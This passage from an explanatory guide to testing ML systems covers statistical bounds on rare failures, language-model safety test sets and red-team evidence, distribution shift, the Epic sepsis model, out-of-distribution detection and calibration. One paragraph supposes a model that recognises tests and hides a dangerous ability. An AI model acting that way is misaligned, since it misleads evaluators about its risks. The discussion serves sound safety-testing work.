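Another complaint is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo chose it to measure the effect on current road safety, which is sensible but doesn't test whether the car is safer than a careful driver. Even if excluding these drivers halved the 58 expected crashes, 3 crashes would still be 90% fewer, and the smallest reduction in the interval would be about 70%.

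The count of 3 could change more easily. Waymo includes a serious-injury crash only after a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case as unknown until the report arrives. Three more confirmed cases would double Waymo's serious-injury crash rate and cut the reduction to 90%. However, the human benchmark isn't corrected for serious crashes missing from police data, which could make the reduction look smaller than it is.

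An outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies must file and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, and that the difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The 68% reduction does not contradict Waymo's 95%, because the study included many less serious crashes, but it shows how much the size of the reduction depends on what counts as a failure.

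### Better than humans, or good enough?

These comparisons use a relative standard, judging driverless cars against human drivers. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, defends this standard by arguing that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while tolerating the deaths human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if an ordinary human driver would otherwise make the trip. A relative standard is also easier to test than a demand for near-perfection, because human drivers crash often enough for their crash rate to be measured.

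Comparing a system with human drivers also has weaknesses. The human benchmark changes over time. NHTSA's national death rate fell from 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 to 1.10 in 2025. An average can also hide uneven results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

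Many systems have no good human record to compare with. For example, nobody has counted how often people turn off their own stair lights at the wrong moment. Such systems need an absolute limit, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set it before any statistical test begins. Cars can be held to both standards, with a relative test for overall harm and absolute limits on particular failures that the public will not accept.

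### Applying the bound to language models

Developers test language models for safety by sending them harmful requests and counting harmful replies. Kaur applies the zero-failure bound to these tests. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. In a service that received a million similar requests a day, a harm rate at that limit would mean about 5,700 harmful replies a day. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, enough to lower the limit to about 1 in 700 if no replies are harmful. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 items.

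The smaller sets are still useful. A run of 299 requests with no harmful response is enough to show a harm rate below 1%, and seven of the eight sets are that large. Comparing two models takes more requests. A developer needs about 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Trials are also easy to miscount when testing language models. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not say how many of them were harmful. Treating each prompt as a trial gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and the rate of harmful responses can't be calculated from the published numbers.

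The test requests may also differ from what users send. Kaur measured the textual similarity between two popular test sets and 9,089 real user queries. The test requests scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and less than 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. A test of harmful requests ought to differ from everyday conversation, which weakens this criticism. Comparing the test requests with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

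For very rare harms, using a more revealing test can provide more evidence than adding requests. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers send hundreds of messages, because each attempt builds on the last.

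The 90% and 10% in this example are assumptions that a developer would have to measure. Measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, so that the team can show how often it finds that ability. Measuring the 10% requires trials on models that are acceptably safe. If a model can recognise a test and hide the ability, a high success rate on the reference model will make the team's later failure to find the ability look more reassuring than it is.

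## Testing for and detecting conditions the data did not cover

The bedtime lights could pass many tests on ordinary nights and still fail when guests stayed over. This is an example of distribution shift, any difference between the data engineers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Testers have to look for new conditions deliberately, and the finished system needs a way to detect the ones they missed.

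### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an image from a doorbell camera, and y the correct output, such as "cat". The probability of meeting a particular pair is P(x) × P(y | x), which equals P(y) × P(x | y). Each common type of shift changes one of these factors:

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. The camera takes more dark pictures in winter, but a picture that shows a cat in June would still show a cat in December.
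- **Label shift:** P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. More patients have influenza in January than in July, with the same symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different output. A family moves the baby to another bedroom, and "turn off the nursery light" now refers to a different lamp.

New categories fit awkwardly into this scheme. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a change in P(y | x) and gives the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that receives a picture of a fox. Every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so getting better at telling dogs from cats doesn't help. The paper also points out that shift can begin with data collection, for instance when someone collecting handwriting samples discards the illegible characters that real writers produce.

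The type of shift determines which test results still apply. If an alarm detects 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, both rates stay the same under label shift, but the share of flagged patients who have sepsis changes. That share is about 31% where 7% of patients develop sepsis, and only about 11% where 2% do.

### How an average hides a weak condition

Suppose a model is right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images. If 5% of the test images are night images, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98%. If 40% of the images in deployment are night images, its accuracy there is 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% = 91%. The error rate is more than four times as high in deployment, although the model is the same and both figures are correct.

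Reporting day and night separately would reveal the problem, but only with enough night images. A test set of 1,000 images at the original mix has 50 night images. If accuracy on those is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 700 night images. Testers should therefore collect extra examples of conditions that matter, even if they are uncommon.

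### Building tests that reveal the problem

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling all their data and setting some aside. If the data come from five hospitals, every hospital then supplies both training and test cases, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a sixth. A better test holds out whole hospitals. Developers fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been held out once. They can also fit the model on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. For a voice assistant, they can hold out whole households, so that no speaker in the test also appears in the training data.

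When a model is tested at held-out hospitals, the number of hospitals matters more than the number of patients. If the model does well at all five, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the share of similar hospitals where it would do badly. This limit assumes the five are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model. Testing on fifty thousand patients at the same five hospitals would make each hospital's result more precise but would not lower the limit.

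*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of stress test. Stratified tests report results for each group within the ordinary test data, such as each skin type. Shifted tests use data that differ in a chosen way, such as images from another camera. Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a tester could check that a home assistant turns off the same lamp when asked to turn off "the lamp by the sofa" and then "the sofa lamp".

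### Reweighting and its limits

When testers know how the mix of inputs will change, they can correct the estimate without collecting new data. They multiply each test result by

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x),

and take the average. In the camera example, each night image gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each day image gets 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, which gives the 91% calculated above. For label shift, the weights are the ratios of the class frequencies, P_use(y) / P_test(y).

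The corrected estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on a few examples. With 1,000 test images, 50 of them taken at night, its margin of error is about 4.5 points. A random sample of 1,000 images from the deployment would have a margin of 1.7 points.

Reweighting fails completely when a condition is missing from the test data. If no test image contains snow, there is nothing to weight more heavily, and the formula divides by zero. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, state the necessary overlap as an assumption of their method: any input from a known category that can occur in use must also have been possible in the original data.

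The weights can also be based on the wrong variable. If all the night images in the test come from lit streets but the deployment includes unlit lanes, the 80% figure for night images no longer applies. Multiplying it by the correct share of night images then gives a wrong estimate that looks precise. Reweighting also fails under concept shift, because the old labels are out of date. For example, reweighting last year's "nursery" commands can't show how well the assistant will do after the baby changes rooms.

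### Equal test scores, different models

An ordinary test can also fail to distinguish between models that will behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but not elsewhere. They demonstrated this by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They changed only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. The 50 versions averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points.

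On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 versions would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. A version's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on altered ones. The spread depended heavily on the type of change. The standard deviation was 0.3 points with altered brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

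The researchers found similar differences among ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting values used in the final stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test was much smaller, with 287 cases against 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that chance alone was unlikely to explain the result (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had confidence scores that were about equally accurate on familiar cameras but not on the new one.

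The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. Accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers checked four types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time.

Underspecification is different from a misleading pattern in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining with another seed would probably not have helped, because the marks predicted cancer in the training images. When the problem is underspecification, some seeds produce better models than others, so developers can train several and keep the one that does best on a stress test. They then need a fresh stress test to estimate its accuracy, because the top score among 50 models is usually partly luck. They also need to test the exact version they plan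 to release, because a retrained copy with the same ordinary score may behave differently.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that updates hospital patients' sepsis risk scores every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

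The researchers measured the model's discrimination, its ability to separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

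Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis rather than from different patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

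Michigan's hospitals also paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting their first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the mix of illnesses had changed. But many of the new patients were extremely ill, and even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. The rise in alerts therefore did not by itself show that the model had become less accurate.

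*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of the original model in two county emergency departments. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The warnings may have come late because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order comes too late to help.

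Epic released a second version in 2022 that did not have this weakness and could be adjusted to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It beat the original at every site, but its performance varied considerably between sites.

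| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of counted cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another hospital's alert threshold could get very different results. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think much of the variation comes from differences in patients, because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with.

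The last row of the table also affects the results. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases rather than 60%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local adjustment in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first counted each patient once, as is usual, taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay for patients who never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each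 true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

Wong and colleagues' analysis of individual predictions gave higher figures, from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model could not score higher just because most sepsis occurs soon after arrival.

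The sepsis model's results by age show why testers should report groups separately. The AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. At the same alert threshold, the model missed 65% of cases in the younger group and wrongly flagged 32% of patients without sepsis in the older one. The overall AUROC of 0.86 looks better partly because older patients get sepsis more often. Ranking them above younger patients raises the overall figure, but that requires knowing only their ages.

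The original sepsis model is a form of logistic regression, an old technology, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second version.

### Larger models and robots

Training on more data reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger image model first trained on about 300 million images. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, almost three times ResNet-50's. But on images with greatly reduced contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy across the versions was 1.9 points, about 20 times as large as on ordinary images.

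In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how well 54 image models of different sizes recognise unfamiliar inputs. Larger models with more training data generally did better, but performance improved slowly when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. They also tested whether a model's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a category, contained enough information to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Even with labelled examples of both, a simple classifier using the largest model's features stayed more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

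Robots add another difficulty because each action changes what the camera sees next. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 tasks with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. The simulated objects and the rules for success stayed the same, so the drop came from the image.

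The study was small, with five tasks and one random seed. The researchers also report no failures in 100 attempts with altered colours, although the robot failed 43 times with normal images. Changing the colours is unlikely to improve the robot that much, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact success rates.

### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Testing before release can't cover every condition, so engineers also try to detect unfamiliar inputs during use. In open-set recognition, a system must sort familiar inputs into known categories and flag inputs that belong to none of them. Most methods calculate a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. How the system responds to a flagged input, such as by declining to answer, is a separate decision.

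The simplest score is the probability of the top category:

s(x) = max P(y = c | x), taken over the known categories c.

If a model assigns a picture probabilities of 97% for "cat", 2% for "dog" and 1% for "fox", the score is the highest of these, 0.97, and the system accepts the picture. If the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, the score is 0.40 and the system might flag the picture.

Another method measures how far the input is from known examples in the model's internal features. Let e(x) be the list of features for an input, μ_c the average list for category c, and Σ a matrix describing how the features vary and move together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

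d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The matrix gives more weight to a difference in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose a category has two unrelated features, with averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input with values of 14 and 6 is two standard deviations from the average on each feature, so d² = 2² + 2² = 8. The system flags inputs that are far from every category.

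A likelihood score estimates P(x), the probability density of an input x under the familiar data. The score comes from a model of the inputs themselves, such as an image generator, and the system flags inputs with low scores.

Engineers have to choose a threshold for each of these scores, and a common choice lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Li and colleagues applied it to 14 image models and found that, for scores based on the models' outputs, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. In a stream of 10,000 images with 100 unfamiliar ones, such a detector would catch at most 40 unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

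### Why no detector works in every setting

Some assumption about unfamiliar inputs is always necessary, as a short proof shows. Suppose engineers train a detector only on daytime pictures of cats, and it should accept cats and flag raccoons. In use, it gets equal numbers of two kinds of picture, A and B, neither of which appeared in training. In one possible case, A shows cats at night and B shows raccoons, and in another the two are swapped. The training data are the same in both cases, so without a further assumption the detector has no basis for deciding which kind to accept.

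The training pictures are identical in both worlds, and so are the unlabelled pictures from use. The detector therefore makes the same decisions in both. Each decision is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates satisfy

e₁ + e₂ = 1,

and at least one of them must be 50% or more. A perfect rule exists in each world, but nothing in the data shows which rule to use. A person could tell the pictures apart only by using other knowledge, such as what raccoons look like.

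Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a condition sufficient for detecting a new category under label shift is no longer sufficient when the known categories can change in other ways. In the worst case, no method is guaranteed to do better than chance.

Detection is also harder when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a blurred shape is three times as common among unfamiliar pictures as among familiar ones. Flagging pictures with that shape as unfamiliar reduces errors only if more than a quarter of all pictures in use are unfamiliar, and that share can't be determined from the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use a standard theory of how much data a learner needs to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several general settings, though they note that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice.

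Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more optimistic results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary from problem to problem. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and they provide learning methods for those cases. However, developers may not know in advance how much data their problem needs.

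Chaudhari and colleagues use unlabelled data from the deployment to search for a rule that flags very few of the original examples but many of the new ones. For example, a rule that flags 0.1% of the old pictures and 6% of the new ones may have found a new category. This works in principle if some rule separates the new category perfectly and the known categories stay within the range of the original data. If the original data had no cats at night, the rule could flag them too, even though cats are a known category. The method also needs a collection of new inputs, so it can't help with the first strange picture a system receives.

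### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores are more fundamentally flawed because they don't measure the probability that an input comes from outside the familiar data. A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about which known category fits, and feature distance depends on what the classifier needed to learn.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with its features for cats, because it had never needed to tell them apart, and feature distance gave an AUROC of 0.537. Top-category probability can also make the opposite error, because a familiar photograph containing several objects may have more than one correct label, which leaves the model uncertain. When the researchers compared such photographs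 with images from new categories, top-category probability gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Using unfamiliar examples to choose the best set of features raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image did worse on others.

Likelihood has a different problem. By Bayes' rule, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the probability that input x is one of them is

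π P(x | unfamiliar) / [π P(x | unfamiliar) + (1 − π) P(x | familiar)].

A likelihood score uses only P(x | familiar), so a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector of unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar values are mostly higher.

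The researchers also tested several proposed remedies. Training a model to be uncertain on a collection of outside images improved detection on most of their tests with new categories, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories under changed conditions. Adding an "other" category worked only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. With cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, a model trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Combining several models, or otherwise measuring uncertainty about the parameters, becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the added data make the models more certain about known categories without providing information about unknown ones.

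This is strong evidence against treating the scores as general detectors of novelty, but weaker evidence against using them to prevent mistakes. One of the language tests used BART, a pretrained model that judged how pairs of sentences relate. At the usual threshold, over 95% of inputs from another dataset, SNLI, passed as familiar, which is no better than chance. But SNLI contains the same kind of task with the same three possible answers, so a model may get many of its items right. Flagging all of them would defeat the purpose of a model that copes with new sentences. Li and colleagues themselves argue that handling a mild change well is often better than detecting it.

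Mahato and Ren similarly point out that a robot may see an unusual view without harm, or a familiar one just before it fails. They therefore trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the steps leading up to a failure. With part of the view covered, its AUROC was 0.972. When they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The 0.972 is probably too high, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and seed.

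Even the best version of this detector raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run with normal images. Some may have been justified, since the robot often failed with normal images too, but a robot that stopped about three times per task would be tiresome to use.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) combines a prediction of danger with a measure of how much evidence supports it. If the danger or the uncertainty is above a threshold, a recovery program takes over from the robot's normal controller. In two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, this reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with earlier methods that also used recovery programs. These are useful gains, but the detector learned from limited data, and Shithil and Liu do not claim that it prevents every unsafe event.

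### Choosing a detector

Before choosing a score, engineers should decide what they need to detect. For a known condition such as darkness, a light sensor or the time of day will usually be more dependable than a learned score. For wrong answers, the probability the model assigns to its top category is a sensible starting point, and engineers can compare it directly with the model's past mistakes. For new categories, distance from the training data, measured in the features of a broadly pretrained model, may work better, but the evidence for this varies with the model and the data.

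Engineers should test the detector on several kinds of unfamiliar input that could plausibly occur, and keep at least one kind out of all tuning. The makers of a doorbell camera might tune its detector on images of foxes and delivery robots, and save raccoons and heavy snow for the final test. If the detector did well on the first group but poorly on the second, that would suggest it had learned only the examples used in tuning.

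Engineers should set the detector's threshold according to how many false alarms people will tolerate. If a camera records 200 familiar images a day and its owner will accept two false alarms a day, 99% of familiar images have to pass. The engineers can then measure how many unfamiliar images the detector catches at that threshold. This is more informative than AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use.

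An overly sensitive detector of unfamiliar inputs is easy to notice because people complain about it or mute it. Most of the inputs it flags may also be ambiguous pictures of familiar things, or the number of flags may jump after a harmless change such as a new camera. Unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses are harder to find because they produce no flag, so someone has to check a random sample of the inputs it accepted. If a sample of 300 contains nothing unfamiliar, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of accepted inputs are unfamiliar.

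## Checking whether a model's confidence can be believed

Most models attach a probability to each answer. The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs relies on that probability, and so does anyone who lets a system act on its confident answers and checks the rest. Testers can find out whether the probabilities are reliable by comparing them with how often the model is right on examples with known answers.

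### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right:

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Testers rarely have enough predictions at exactly 83.1% to check this directly. They sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a common summary called the expected calibration error (ECE):

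ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a doorbell camera makes 1,000 predictions about who or what is at the door.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The model is overconfident by 5 percentage points in every bin, so its ECE is 0.05. Overall, it is right 80% of the time.

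Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Its ECE is zero, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC used for the sepsis scores measures this too, with right answers in place of patients who had sepsis. The first model scores 0.71, and the second scores 0.5 because its confidence is always the same. A person with time to check 100 predictions would find 50 of the first model's 200 errors by checking its least confident answers, but only about 20 of the second model's, because they would have to pick at random.

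Better calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination. Subtracting 5 points from each of the first model's confidences would cut its ECE to zero, but the order of the predictions, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, finds that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. For language models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe well-calibrated methods that have difficulty telling right from wrong attempts at the same question.

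### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the camera's 95% group, the score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925. The other groups score 0.2125 and 0.2525, and the weighted average is 0.1445. The model that always gives 80% scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which is worse even though it is perfectly calibrated.

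The Brier score, where lower is better, has three parts. The first is the baseline of 0.16, which a model with 80% accuracy would score if it gave every prediction 80% confidence. The camera model's groups differ in accuracy, which lowers its score by 0.018. Its 5-point calibration error adds 0.0025, the square of that error. Recalibration could remove only the 0.0025.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

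q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The model can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.7, the average score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Scoring by the distance |p − y| would reward exaggeration, because the average score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, so a model that always reports 80% can get a perfect result.

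Many models are trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. This score is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. In a choice between two answers, a mistake made with 99.9% confidence scores 6.9, three times as much as one made with 90% confidence. The Brier scores for the same two mistakes are 1.00 and 0.81. Many papers calculate the Brier score from the probabilities of all the categories, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones here.

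The scoring rule can follow from the decision the probability is used to make. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts with the loss from each possible action and scores a forecast by the loss from acting on it. Suppose a home assistant's confidence is off in the same way as the camera's, and a wrong guess is 12 times as annoying as a clarifying question. At a stated confidence of 95%, the expected annoyance of guessing is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, compared with 1 for asking, so the assistant guesses. Its real accuracy is 90%, so the expected annoyance of guessing is actually 1.2, and it should have asked. Over 600 such requests, the 5-point error causes as much extra annoyance as 120 questions.

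### How bins and averages mislead

ECE depends on how testers choose the bins. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 70%, half have 90%, and both halves are right 80% of the time. With separate bins the ECE is 0.10. With one bin from 60% to 100%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

Narrow bins cause the opposite error, because each holds few predictions and its accuracy varies by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with confidences close to 80%. If testers sort them into ten bins of 100, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.03. With 100 bins of ten, the average is about 0.10. Published ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless the number of bins and the size of the test set are similar. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while others use bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

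The camera's results show why bin size matters. The accuracy of the 600 most confident predictions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so their 5-point gap is probably real. For the 100 least confident, the margin is about 10 points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, but not how many predictions are in each bin. Testers should print those counts beside the diagram and also report the Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins.

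A calibration score averaged over all inputs can also hide poor calibration on one group. Suppose the earlier camera model, which was right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images, gives 98% confidence to every answer. On a test set with 5% night images, it is right about 98% of the time, so its ECE is close to zero, even though it is overconfident by 18 percentage points at night.

Testers should therefore calculate calibration for each group separately, remembering that if they check many groups, a few may look badly calibrated by chance.

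### Softmax and temperature scaling

In most classifiers, confidence comes from a function called softmax. The network computes a score z for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(category k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

The softmax formula turns scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" into 84%, 11% and 4%. These look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the answers are right.

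Training with a proper scoring rule would produce calibrated probabilities if every example were new, but the network sees the same examples many times. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can still improve its score by pushing the probabilities it gives the correct answers closer to 100%. This confidence carries over to new examples, where the network makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its logarithmic score on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they didn't claim to have shown the cause.

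Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a model's confidence. It divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second.

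On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, this correction cut the 110-layer classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable values raised the ECE to 25.5%, because 5,000 held-out images were too few to fit that many values.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

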